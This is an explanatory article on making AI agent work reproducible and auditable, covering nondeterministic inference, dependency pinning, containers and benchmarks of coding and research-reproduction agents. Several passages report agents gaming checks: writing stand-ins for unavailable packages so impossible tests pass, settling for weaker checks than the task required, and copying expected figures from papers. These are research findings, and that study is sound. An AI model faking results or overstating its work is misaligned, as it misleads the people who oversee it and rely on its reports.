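# Reproducible and auditable AI agent work: scripts, records and human oversight

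## What it means to repeat and to check an agent's work

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, carries it out through a tool, reads the result and chooses again. Agents write software and also act directly on files, databases and accounts. An agent's work is reproducible if someone else can repeat it with the same code, inputs and environment and get the same result. It is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for an outsider to establish what the agent did, whether the rules allowed it and who was responsible. Work can have either property without the other.

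In a hypothetical case, an operations manager tells an agent to deactivate every customer account that nobody has logged into for two years. A few minutes later, the agent reports that it has deactivated 412 of the 12,000 accounts in the company's database.

The model produces only text. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, assembles the model's input, executes what the model requests and returns the results. Each such request is a tool call. In this example, one call might fetch the last-login dates, and another might set the chosen accounts to "inactive". After that update, 412 customers can no longer log in. A change like this, outside the agent, is called a side effect. A run is everything from the manager's instruction to the last action. The record of the run is all the stored evidence of it, such as the harness's files, the database's own log or an e-mail of approval.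 The transcript is the part of the record that contains the model's input, its output text and its tool calls in order.

The figure of 412 comes from the model's closing message, so it is a claim about the database. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI developer Anthropic, gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Similarly, the agent that reported 412 may have counted the accounts its query found, and the update may have failed on thirty of them.

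### What a colleague needs and what an auditor needs

Suppose a disk fails that evening and the company restores the database from the previous night's backup. The 412 accounts are active again, and a colleague has to repeat the work. The manager's instruction is not enough for her to do this. She needs the query the agent ran and the cut-off date it used, because counting "two years" back from today includes accounts that yesterday's cut-off excluded. She also needs the backup as the starting state. If the agent wrote a program, she needs the right versions of the software it depends on.

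Blum and Schenkel (2025), in *Computational Reproducibility*, describe four ways in which research code can depend on numpy, a Python library for numerical work. The code can import the library without further instructions, or it can come with instructions to install numpy, to install a particular version, or to install a particular version with a particular release of Python. Only the last is a good candidate for getting comparable output. Of 151,759 code repositories for computer science papers, 46.6% contained a type of file used to describe the software environment. The share whose environment a stranger could rebuild from those files is lower, because some of the files name no versions and some are empty.

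Suppose instead that a customer complains about the company closing her account, which she says she used last month. An auditor has to find out whether the agent closed it, what last-login date the database held at the time, who gave the instruction and with what authority, and what else the agent did. He also has to know whether anyone could have edited the evidence since. He can't learn any of this from a working copy of the script, and he may never need to run it.

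In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) start from a similar complaint. An agent reads customer records, drafts an e-mail and sends it on an employee's behalf, and the next day the recipient reports that the e-mail disclosed something it should not have. They ask what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. In *NovaFabric*, a technical report on the recorder he develops for agent runs, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) also asks whether anyone can trust the record and what else the run affected.

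Recent systems distinguish between checking an agent's work and repeating it in what they let an auditor do. *RECLAIM* (2026) tests whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine learning papers, and uses a separate language model to grade every finished run. This auditor treats the agent's final report as a set of unverified claims, traces each number to the execution that produced it and recomputes scores from the saved outputs, but never repeats the agent's work. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) has two settings for its auditing agents. One lets them only read the trace of a run, which is enough for review. The other also lets them write and execute, which they need to do to reproduce a reported result.

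### Repeatability, reproducibility and replicability

Scientists have argued over these words for decades, and the two best-known sets of definitions in English still differ. One is in *Artifact Review and Badging*, from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a learned society that awards badges to papers whose code and data pass a review. ACM's definitions are based on artifacts, which are digital objects, such as scripts and datasets, that the authors made for a study or that the experiment generated. The other set is in *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine.

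| Term | ACM, current usage | National Academies |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Researchers can reliably repeat their own computation | No definition of their own; they note that metrologists use the word for repeated measurements by one operator on the same equipment |
| Reproducibility | An independent group gets the same result with the author's artifacts | Consistent results from the same input data, code, methods and conditions of analysis |
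| Replicability | An independent group gets the same result with artifacts of its own making | Consistent results across studies of the same question, each with its own data |

In 2020 ACM swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" to bring computing into line with other fields, following discussions with a US information standards body, according to ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020). Computing papers from 2018 and 2022 may therefore use the same word with opposite meanings. Since the swap, ACM and the Academies have had similar definitions of reproducibility, but they still differ on replicability. ACM asks for new tools and a new team, while the Academies ask for new data and accept the same investigators in the same laboratory.

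In the account example, the result is repeatable if the manager runs the saved script twice on copies of the backup and gets the same accounts both times. A colleague who gets them with the same script has reproduced the result. If he sees only the instruction, writes his own query and gets the same accounts, he has replicated it in ACM's sense. Replication is the best of the three checks on whether the original query was right, because rerunning a script repeats any mistakes in it. The Academies' sense of replication has little use here, because new data would mean another company's customers, and there is no reason to expect that 412 of them would also be dormant.

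A scientific result is usually a finding about the world, whereas an agent's result is often a change to it, which makes "the same result" harder to define. ACM's original badge rules required only agreement within a tolerance that suits the experiment. The National Academies expect nearly bit-for-bit agreement in many cases of reproduction. For customer accounts the tolerance is zero, and the check should compare individual accounts rather than totals, because two runs can each deactivate 412 accounts but differ on thirty of them. The starting state matters just as much. If the colleague runs a correct script on the live database an hour after the agent did, it finds nothing left to deactivate and returns 0.

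Giving the agent the same instruction again differs from running its script again. The model may write a different query, because of both the model itself and the service that hosts it. Seyedkazemi Ardebili calls such a re-run a new experiment. In *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, a preprint on agents that make financial decisions, Han (2026) asks whether the current system gives a stable answer over repeated runs, whether that answer matches the one on file, whether the system reaches it by materially the same process, and whether the text is identical. An agent that now deactivates the same 390 accounts on every attempt gives a stable answer but does not reproduce the recorded 412.

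### Auditability and its neighbours

Nian and colleagues treat accountability as the goal and define it as an auditor's ability to determine whether the system complied with policy and to assign responsibility if it did not. Auditability is the system property that makes this possible, and they divide it into five conditions, ranging from recoverable actions to protected evidence. Their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable. This is nearly true by definition, because they define accountability by what an auditor can determine. In the everyday sense of the word, a court might hold a company accountable for 412 wrongful deactivations without any record from the agent. Auditability without accountability is probably the more important problem in practice, because a complete record makes nobody accountable if no one reads it or if the person who reads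 it has no power to act.

Observability means that operators can see how a system is running, including its response times, its errors and the order of its tool calls. For the account run, a dashboard might show four tool calls, no errors and a duration of nine seconds. That helps an engineer with a slow agent, but it doesn't show an auditor the list of accounts or who approved the change. Nian and colleagues object that such dashboards can omit approvals, the caller's identity and any protection against editing. Seyedkazemi Ardebili faults observability products for keeping records in databases where they can still be changed. These researchers build their own auditing tools, so their verdicts on other products deserve some caution. Even without those verdicts, observability differs from auditing because a tool for watching a system doesn't need to record everything or prove what happened.

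An explanation gives the reason for a model's choice. Han describes a bank that has a faithful explanation of a mortgage refusal but lacks the historical data to reconstruct the decision, and a bank that can perfectly re-run its screening for money laundering but cannot establish why the system escalated a case. Auditability can also exist without explanation. An auditor can show that the agent deactivated a given account at 14:02, on the manager's instruction and against company policy, without explaining why the model picked the column it did. If the model generates a reason for its choice, the auditor has to check that claim too, because a plausible account of a decision may not describe the process that led to it.

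### Four cases

Suppose the company has kept only the script and the backup, and the colleague gets the same 412 accounts every time. The work is reproducible but not auditable. She can show what the script does, but not that the agent ran this version of it on the live database, that anyone with authority asked for it, or that the agent didn't also send each customer a message.

Work done with hosted models, which run on a provider's machines, can easily be auditable but not repeatable. Suppose the manager had asked the agent to spare customers whose support notes suggest that they plan to return. The model reads the notes and decides account by account, while the harness stores every note, answer and update in a protected log. An auditor can follow all 412 decisions. But a year later the provider has withdrawn the model, so no one can run it again to reproduce those answers. *Pollard* (2026),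 on a system for controlling and replaying agent runs, makes the same distinction about its own experiments: outsiders can audit every total it reports, but new runs on hosted models would be fresh experiments with random variation. The hazard-analysis tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) logs a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each prompt and response because providers do not guarantee identical output. By default it keeps only the hashes, which an auditor can use to confirm a text that someone still has, but not to recover a lost one.

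Work can also be reproducible and auditable but still wrong. For example, an agent's script might close accounts whose last login was more than two years ago, and treat an empty last-login field as older than that. Customers who signed up last week and haven't logged in yet have an empty field, so the script closes their accounts too. Every repetition closes the same new accounts, and the log records each closure correctly. Still, anyone who reads the script can find the mistake, and the log lists the accounts to reopen.

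Han kept every agent's output and measured a related failure in chains of agents that pass reports along until the last one decides a financial case. Repeated runs matched their most common verdict 75.0% of the time with five agents and 87.5% with forty, but the longer chains had also begun to give every case the same verdict. On a scale where 0 means identical verdicts for all cases in a category, the spread of verdicts fell from 0.324 to 0.086. With forty agents, the system escalated all eight money-laundering cases, including some that smaller configurations had cleared. The model was small, eight cases are few, and with a larger model the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The result shows that verdicts can be stable but useless, though it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

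Finally, the agent's work can be correct without being reproducible or auditable. Suppose it closes exactly the right 412 accounts by clicking through an administration page, with no script, no log and no note in the database of who changed what. No customer is harmed, but nobody can tell these accounts apart from those that staff closed years ago, and the manager cannot distinguish this run from one that went wrong.

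### Where the norms come from

The expectation that others can repeat a computation comes from scientific computing. The National Academies recount that Jon Claerbout launched a movement for "reproducible research" in the 1990s, with early work on processing seismic recordings. Because small mistakes in code could lead to serious errors in published results, he wanted researchers to share their code and data routinely. The audit trail comes from accounting. An auditor traces a figure in the books back to an invoice and to the person who approved the payment, without making the payment again. Software change control adds the practice of logging each change to a running system, having a second person approve it and keeping a way to undo it. All three traditions apply to an agent that closes accounts, because it runs computations, acts on the company's behalf and changes a live system.

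"Norm" here covers rules of different force. Some are engineering custom, such as the sysartifacts rules for a 2026 conference, which require scripts to handle a forgotten argument or being run twice sensibly. Others are instructions to the model, such as a line in the agent's input telling it to list the accounts before it changes any. Technical standards bind the organisations that adopt them, while laws bind regardless, and some include duties to keep logs. Unlike the others, an instruction works only as far as the model follows it, so a manager who wants the list of accounts every time has to have the harness produce it.

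## Why running an agent again can give a different result

If the manager gives the agent the same instruction again on a fresh copy of the same backup, the agent might deactivate 415 accounts instead of 412, or the same 412 after different tool calls. Some of the variation arises because the servers running the model use randomness to pick words, round off numbers and process many users' requests together. The rest arises when the provider changes the model or the agent's tools return different data.

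### Random sampling

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, the model computes a probability for every possible token, and the serving software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that when the agent writes its query, "before" the cut-off date has a probability of 0.9 and "on or before" has 0.1. About one run in ten will also close the accounts of customers who last logged in on the cut-off date.

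The temperature setting controls how much the random draw favours likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token. Callers can also keep the random draw but fix the seed, the number from which the software derives its random choices. According to *Predictable Outputs*, a page in the model provider Cohere's documentation, consecutive requests with the same seed return the same tokens. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, computes the random noise from the seed, so the same input and seed always give the same token.

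Not every provider offers these controls. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, warns in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the temperature setting. Anthropic's reference documentation for earlier models that accepted the setting said that results would not be fully deterministic even at temperature zero. Temperature zero removes the random draw, so any remaining variation must come from changes in the probabilities themselves.

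### Rounding and batch size

Models calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250, because 1,253.4 has to be rounded. This rounding means that the order of addition can change the result. A computer evaluates 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) as 0.1, where 1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. But it evaluates (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 as 0, because 0.1 + 1e20 rounds to 1e20.

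Both examples come from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The post also shows that adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gives 102 different totals, although the true total is zero.

The same additions in the same order always give the same rounded total, so something must change the order for the total to differ. Thinking Machines Lab found that the cause isn't the unpredictable order in which the cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish their work. When it multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit. Generating text with a model doesn't normally involve any operation whose result depends on which core finishes first. The order in which cores finish had been a common explanation, and the programmer Willison (2025) writes in *Defeating Nondeterminism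 in LLM Inference*, a short note on the post, that he had believed it too.

The lab traces the variation to batching instead. A server collects requests from many users and processes them together as a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The small GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up the work according to batch size. If the batch is large, each core can do a whole sum for one request. If it is small, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum between several cores and adds the partial totals. This changes the order of addition, which changes the rounding.

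One user's probabilities therefore shift very slightly with the number of other people using the server. Usually this has no visible effect. But when the two most probable tokens are almost tied, different rounding can reverse their order, so the software picks a different token even at temperature zero. The model builds the rest of its answer on that token, so the two answers can differ from that point on. The server would repeat its output if every user sent the same requests again at the same moments, but no single user can arrange that.

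Batch-invariant kernels add up the numbers for each request in the same order, whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab had to change normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the operation in which the model combines information from earlier tokens. For matrix multiplication, it used one configuration for all batch sizes, which reduced speed by about 20%. For attention, it fixed the size of the pieces into which the kernel divides the earlier tokens, rather than the number of pieces. A standard kernel might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 at one time and into a different number of pieces at another. The new kernel always makes three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

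To test the fix, the lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. With standard kernels, it got 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 runs produced the same first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

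That experiment used one prompt, but later work suggests that the effect is common. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran 1,319 school maths problems through SGLang at temperature zero under three levels of load. With one model, the text changed between loads on 790 problems and the final answer changed on 33. With a larger model, the text changed on 484 and the final answer on 16. The first model's accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so an accuracy score would not have shown that individual answers were changing. SGLang's deterministic mode gave the same text at every load but was no more accurate.

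### The price of deterministic serving

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't adapt to the batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the lab's improved batch-invariant version. In September 2025, LMSYS reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang's deterministic mode, using a small model on one GPU. On larger models spread over four GPUs, Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another open-source serving program, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the normal modes.

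The Detent system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. It keeps the fast kernels and fixes only the few values through which the batch affects which kernel is chosen. The largest gaps between Detent and the existing deterministic modes occurred on overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. In two comparisons at loads the servers could sustain, those modes still took about twice as long as Detent. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to fixed shapes, and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant serving. Both results come from the systems' own developers, but they suggest that the slowdown from deterministic serving will shrink.

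The slowdown can also affect users who did not request deterministic output. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), a batch of eleven requests lost 56% of its throughput because one of them required deterministic output. *LLM-42* suggests that this may be why operators mostly reserve the option for debugging and verification. *Vosti* (2026), published eight months later, says that vLLM, SGLang and the model developer DeepSeek have since added related modes to their production software.

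SGLang's deterministic inference option is off by default, and users switch it on with a flag, according to the current documentation, *Deterministic Inference*. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still labels its version a beta feature. It works on recent Nvidia GPUs and some AMD and Intel hardware, and the tested models include DeepSeek-V3, several Qwen models and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. Operators should test it on their own machines, because when Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tried the first version of vLLM's code in *Batch-invariance*, none of the small models they tested was batch-invariant.

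A company can use these switches only if it runs the server itself or can persuade its provider to use them. Even then, Detent's outputs match only within one deployment, which Xin and colleagues define as the same model, serving software, settings, and type and number of GPUs. Someone with a different GPU may get different text.

### When the model or the data changes

Providers replace and withdraw models, and a new model may answer the same request differently or reject it. Cohere warns that updates to a model behind the scenes may invalidate a seed. Anthropic's *Migration guide* describes a combination of settings that Claude Opus 4.8 accepts and Opus 5 rejects with an error. The colleague can at least see from an error that something has changed. It is worse if the service silently ignores a setting, as with Claude Sonnet 5's temperature, because an old program that sets the temperature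 to zero still runs, but the setting has no effect.

The tools can also return different results because the world has changed. If the manager repeats the instruction a day later on the live database, some customers will have logged in since and the two-year cut-off will have moved. The agent should then choose different accounts, and a test that required the same 412 would wrongly fail it.

### How small differences add up

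An agent may call the model dozens of times in one run, and a change at one step becomes part of the input to the next. For example, if each step has a 0.98 probability of repeating exactly, independently of the others, a 50-step run repeats in full with probability 0.98^50, or about 36%. If the probability per step is 0.999, the full run repeats about 95% of the time.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that steps repeat independently. If 49 steps always repeat and one never does, the average is still 0.98, but the run never repeats in full. If all 50 steps repeat together in 98% of re-runs and none repeat in the rest, 98% of runs repeat in full. So the manager can't work out from a per-step average how often the whole run will repeat, and she has to measure that directly. The calculation also counts harmless differences, such as a reworded comment in a query, as failures to repeat.

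### Repeated runs of financial agents

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) measures how often whole runs repeat. The latest version covers 2,957 runs on two invented financial tasks with 50 cases each. In one, the agent investigates a suspicious transaction and decides whether to dismiss the alert, investigate further or escalate it. In the other, it handles a data-quality problem by fixing it, escalating it or quarantining the record. The seven models were Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-OSS 20B, Granite 3.3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Models that ran locally did each case eight times, and those hosted by a provider did each case three times.

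Khatchadourian counted a case as repeated only if all its runs agreed. He applied this test to the final decision, to the set of tools the agent used, and to the exact sequence of tool names. The results for the data-quality task were:

| Model | Runs per case | Same decision | Same set of tools | Same tool sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 84% | 80% | 74% |
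| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 94% | 76% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 84% | 56% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4 (25 cases) | 3 | 64% | 36% | 20% |

Comparing only the decisions can therefore miss differences in the actions. In one case involving a negative trade price, Claude Sonnet 4 chose quarantine all three times but called the tool for alerting a human only once. In the account example, this would be like two runs deactivating the same 412 accounts, but only one run also e-mailing the customers. The reverse also happened. In three transaction cases, GPT-OSS called the same tools in the same order every time but reached different decisions.

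The table isn't a fair ranking of the models, because they had different numbers of runs and different settings. More runs give a model more chances to produce a different answer. A model that chooses one label 90% of the time and another 10% of the time would choose the same label in every run in 73% of cases with three runs, but in only 43% with eight. The local models and Gemini ran at temperature zero, but the requests to Claude didn't set a temperature, and Anthropic's default is 1.0, so some of Claude's variation is probably ordinary random sampling. Some of the agreement may also come from a flaw in the software that read the decisions. When it found no valid decision in an agent's answer, it filled in a default, and the logs don't record where this happened.

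*Replayable Financial Agents* does not show that consistent agents are right more often. An earlier conference abstract of the paper reported a correlation of 0.45 between determinism and faithfulness, meaning how well the evidence supported an agent's output. The latest version drops that correlation and explains that the "faithfulness" score in the logs recorded only whether a decision matched the label written for the case.

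Newer models show the same gap between decisions and actions. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran the same two tasks three times per case in July 2026, using GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. This time he measured the share of runs that matched the most common result, which was 95% and 94% for decisions but only 52% and 45% for the full sequence of tool calls, including arguments and results. Some differences were trivial, such as a reworded reason for escalating. Others changed the information the agent had. In one case, Sonnet's search terms for past fixes varied slightly between runs, and it found no history in one run but a record of 50 earlier cases in the other two.

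Two small local models were much more consistent on a separate task that always required the same four tools. In every case with complete data, all eight runs gave the same decision, text and tool calls. Giving an agent fewer choices may therefore improve repeatability more than changing the model, although both the models and the tasks differed between these experiments.

### Would a deterministic model be enough?

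If the company runs an open model on its own server, with batch-invariant kernels, temperature zero and a fixed model version, the same input always gives the same output. But the agent's input includes whatever its tools return, so new logins or a later cut-off date can still change the result. Even on a restored backup, a different timestamp in a tool's output changes the input slightly, which can change a deterministic model's response.

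If the agent leaves behind a script that always selects the same accounts from the same data, the colleague can repeat the work without using a model. The model therefore doesn't need to be deterministic either, and it doesn't matter that the agent might write a different script tomorrow.

Determinism is more valuable when the work depends on the model's judgement, as when an agent reads support notes to decide which customers plan to return. No simple query can replace that judgement, so repeating it requires either a model that gives the same answers or a record of the original ones. A deterministic model also helps an auditor check the record. As Xin and colleagues point out, anyone with the same deployment and settings can run a request again and compare the output bit for bit. If the log shows that the model chose to close an account, but the model chooses to keep it when the request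 is run again, then either the log is wrong or the company has misreported its setup.

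## Making AI-written code run the same way elsewhere

A colleague can repeat the agent's work from a saved script only if the script runs on her machine. A Python script that worked in the agent's session might stop at the first line on her laptop because it needs a database library that the agent's machine had and hers doesn't.

Installing the library may not be enough, because the installed version may be newer and return dates in another format. The script may also read a list of exempt customers from a file that exists only in the agent's working folder. It may get the database's address from an environment variable (a setting that the operating system passes to programs) and log in with a password that somebody stored on the agent's machine months ago. Nobody should save the password with the code, but the script can name the credential it needs so that each user supplies their own.

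Fixes made directly in the terminal are harder to spot. When a program fails because a system library is missing, an agent may install the library from the terminal and carry on. The program then works on that machine, but no file in the project contains the installation command.

### How often AI-written projects run on a clean machine

In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) gave 100 prompts to three coding agents: Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.1, OpenAI's Codex 0.52.0 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Forty prompts asked for Python projects, 35 for JavaScript and 25 for Java. Each prompt told the agent to list every dependency with its version and to make the project fully reproducible in a clean environment. They then tried all 300 projects on a Linux machine that they reset to the same 91 packages each time. A project passed only if it ran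 without human repair.

Of the 300 projects, 205 (68.3%) ran as delivered. The rate was 89.2% for Python, 61.9% for JavaScript and 44.0% for Java. Missing packages caused only 10 of the 95 failures. The researchers attributed 50 to bugs in the code. Another 16 projects were too malformed to process, and 14 ran but needed an outside service, such as a database, to work fully. Some of the bugs were wrong assumptions about where files would be, so it isn't always clear whether the code or the environment was at fault.

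Two of the researchers later ran a larger test, reported in *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (Vangala and Malik, 2026). They gave 50 tasks in four languages to newer versions of the three agents, but did not name the exact models. This time, when a project failed, the agent saw the error message and had up to ten attempts to repair it. First-attempt success rates ranged from 18% (Claude Code in Java) to 96% (Claude Code in JavaScript). After repairs, every combination of agent and language reached at least 94%.

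Claude Code had managed 80% in Java in the earlier study, and Gemini's rate in Python fell from 100% to 32%. The tasks and test machines were different, so these figures don't show that the agents got worse, but they do suggest that a company shouldn't choose an agent for a language based on either study. The more useful result is that error messages from a clean machine helped a lot. In C++, 28 of Claude Code's 32 failed first attempts assumed that a system library, such as the encryption library OpenSSL, was already installed, and the agent repaired all 28 once it saw the error.

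### Claimed, working and runtime dependencies

Vangala and colleagues distinguish three sets of packages. Claimed dependencies are those the agent lists. Working dependencies are the claimed ones plus any that a person has to add before the code runs. Runtime dependencies also include the packages that those packages need. In one machine learning project, the agent listed three packages but left out numpy, which the code also imported, and the program loaded 52 packages when it ran.

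The researchers found that declared dependencies expanded 13.5-fold on average at run time. Most of this expansion is normal, because a package manager also installs the packages that each declared package needs. For example, when a Python project declares the data library pandas, the package manager also installs numpy and four others, so one declared package becomes six. Listing only pandas is not a mistake, but it can cause problems later if nobody has fixed the versions of the other five, because the package manager may choose different ones next year. The additional packages also give a security reviewer more code to check.

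The figure of 13.5 is also doubtful. It is the plain average of three multipliers in one of the paper's equations, and a chart in the same paper gives much lower ones. The follow-up study compares the packages finally installed with those the agent first declared:

| Language | Chart, 2025 | Equation, 2025 | Follow-up, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 2.5 | 12.3 | 2.1 |
| JavaScript | 1.0 | 9.7 | 11.4 |
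| Java | 9.5 | 18.4 | 4.0 |

More worryingly, the follow-up found that the declared list itself is unstable. Vangala and Malik gave Claude Code the same tasks three times, in fresh conversations, and it never produced the same list of packages in all three. For a typical Python task, the three lists named five or six packages between them and had almost none in common. A security team that has approved one version of a generated project therefore can't assume that the approval covers the next. Many of the packages were also unnecessary. On tasks that the researchers judged solvable with the language's built-in library, Claude Code still added outside packages about 92% of the time. Asking the agent to avoid outside packages is probably the easiest way to make a small script portable.

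### Lock files and containers

A lock file lists the exact version of every package in a working installation, including indirect dependencies, often with a checksum for each. The package manager writes the file from the versions it has selected, so it is more reliable than a list the model generates from its training. Vangala and colleagues want researchers to publish a lock file with AI-generated code. Another researcher can then install the same packages a year later, if the online registry still offers them.

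A lock file usually doesn't cover system libraries, and it helps only if people and agents install from it. *SetupX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent called Repo2Run tried to set up a home-automation project. The locked versions conflicted, so the agent fell back on an ordinary installation, which brought in other versions that caused further errors.

A container packages a program with its language runtime, libraries and system files, so it can run on any compatible machine. The instructions for building one are written in a Dockerfile (named after Docker, a common container tool), and the result is called an image. If the agent saves an image of the machine it has been working on, the image includes the fixes it typed by hand. A colleague can then run the program but may not be able to tell what the agent changed. If the agent instead writes a Dockerfile and builds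 the image from scratch, a forgotten fix shows up as an error. Repo2Run does this by turning the commands that succeeded into a Dockerfile, then rebuilding the environment from it as a check. A Dockerfile that specifies the latest version of something can still produce a different image next month, so keeping the Dockerfile, the lock file and the image is worthwhile.

Containers use the kernel (the core of the operating system) and graphics drivers of the machine they run on. This dependence matters little for a script that updates accounts but a lot for some research software. In *DeployBench*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked agents to set up the software behind 51 published papers on new virtual machines, without containers. Of these tasks, 22 needed a graphics processor and five required the agent to build its own Linux kernel.

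### Seeds, data checksums and a single command

Programs can make random choices separately from the model that wrote them. If the account script picks 20 accounts for a person to check, a fixed seed makes it pick the same 20 from the same list each time. The seed doesn't affect the rest of the script, and a new version of the random number library may produce a different selection from the same seed.

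A checksum is a hash of a whole file. The colleague can compare checksums to confirm that her copy of the backup is identical to the one the script used. If they differ, she knows that something changed, but not what. A matching checksum also doesn't show who made the file, so she needs a signed statement of its origin to establish that. A live database changes constantly, so the agent has to export the relevant tables at the start and take the checksum of the export.

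Even with all these files, she has to know the order in which to use them. A single command can build the environment, check the data and run the script in the right order. This also makes it less likely that a step exists only in the agent's terminal history. The command should take the cut-off date as a parameter so that nobody has to edit the code to change it.

*ExecuGraph* (2026), a paper on generating server software with language models, combines most of these measures. One command regenerates each table of results, using pinned packages, a Dockerfile, recorded fingerprints of the models and fixed seeds. The paper still does not guarantee bit-for-bit identical results on different hardware, because graphics processors may round differently.

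### Testing in a fresh environment

Any of these measures can contain mistakes, so the agent should test the whole package before it reports success. For the account script, the agent would start an empty container, install from the lock file, load the backup, run the one command and compare the resulting list with the original 412 accounts. It should run the test on a copy of the data so that any mistakes are found before they reach customers.

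How many projects pass a check depends on how strict it is. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) reports Zhou and colleagues' finding that 90% of a set of Python projects passed when a check looked for missing imports without running the code, but only 38% passed when the check imported the packages.

Agents often choose weak checks for themselves. In DeployBench, a hidden test runs a short version of an experiment from each paper. For a paper on training language models, for example, the test trains a model for three steps and looks for the output files, so loading the library isn't enough. The best of five models, GPT-5.3-Codex, passed on 51.0% of the tasks, and the worst on 7.8%. In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent stopped of its own accord, often after checking something easier than the task required. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that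 work on the command line, describes a run in which the agent repeatedly built software and checked imports, but the package it had to install was still missing at the end.

An agent can also pass a test by faking a missing package. In a student project at Uppsala University, Matter built software projects that needed a package the agents had no legitimate way to get, for instance because it was on a private company server. The agents should have reported the problem. Instead, in a simple harness, both models he tried (Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna) got the tests to pass in all 16 runs, typically by writing a stand-in for the package. The tests still passed when Matter moved the finished work to a fresh container, because the stand-in moved with it.

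A tool for reporting problems made no difference on its own, and neither model used it. Both models stopped cheating, in all 16 runs each, when Matter also added a direct rule against stand-ins and ended the run as soon as the agent reported a problem. The same measures had no effect when added to Repo2Run's existing prompt, and all 16 runs still passed the impossible tests. This phase covered only two impossible projects, so the rates may not hold elsewhere, but the failure is easy to produce.

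One response is to check the environment independently of the agent that built it. SetupX uses one model to look for faults in a finished environment and another to verify each alleged fault. Zhou and colleagues report that 92% of its environments passed, against 73% for Claude Code, although they also used their own checking method to decide which passed. In Matter's tests, however, SetupX accepted the stand-ins in 15 of 16 runs before he added his measures. A simpler safeguard is for the harness, rather than the agent, to keep the approved list of packages and install them from their official source. If a package isn't available there, the installation fails and a person finds out.

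### Agents that reproduce published research

Published research is a good test of whether agents can check other people's code, because the expected results are already on record. In an early attempt, *REPRO-Bench* (2025), agents read social science papers and their code and rated how reproducible each paper was on a four-point scale. The best agent was right 21.4% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

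In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave agents the narrower job of running the original code on the original data and reporting particular results. Their benchmark, SocSci-Repro-Bench, has 221 tasks from 54 papers. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 got 93.4% of the tasks right, and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex got 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78.0% of the papers, and Codex did so for 35.8%.

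Much of the difference came from the state of the code. The researchers did not add missing packages or correct file paths that worked only on the original author's computer. Claude Code got past these problems every time, while Codex produced no answer on 17.8% of tasks. Apart from a few tasks with missing data, the benchmark contains only results that came out identically when people ran the code three times. The scores therefore measure how well agents handle reproducible research, and an agent would probably do worse on an average paper.

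Ten tasks were impossible because data or code was missing. Given only the replication files, both agents always recognised this. When the researchers added the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90.0%, because the agents tended to take the expected numbers from the paper. When the prompt also encouraged them to match the published findings, Claude Code scored 70.0% and Codex 60.0%. Ten tasks are too few to compare the agents, but they show why any second agent the company uses to check the account script shouldn't see the figure of 412 until it has reported its own.

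In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues also withheld the original code. They gave agents the data, a description of the methods and blank tables to fill in, and the agents had to write the analysis themselves. Human reviewers had already reproduced all 48 papers. With the three best agents, more than 85% of the estimated effects had the same sign as in the paper, and more than 70% fell within the original 95% confidence intervals. In early trials, agents that could see the results often copied them.

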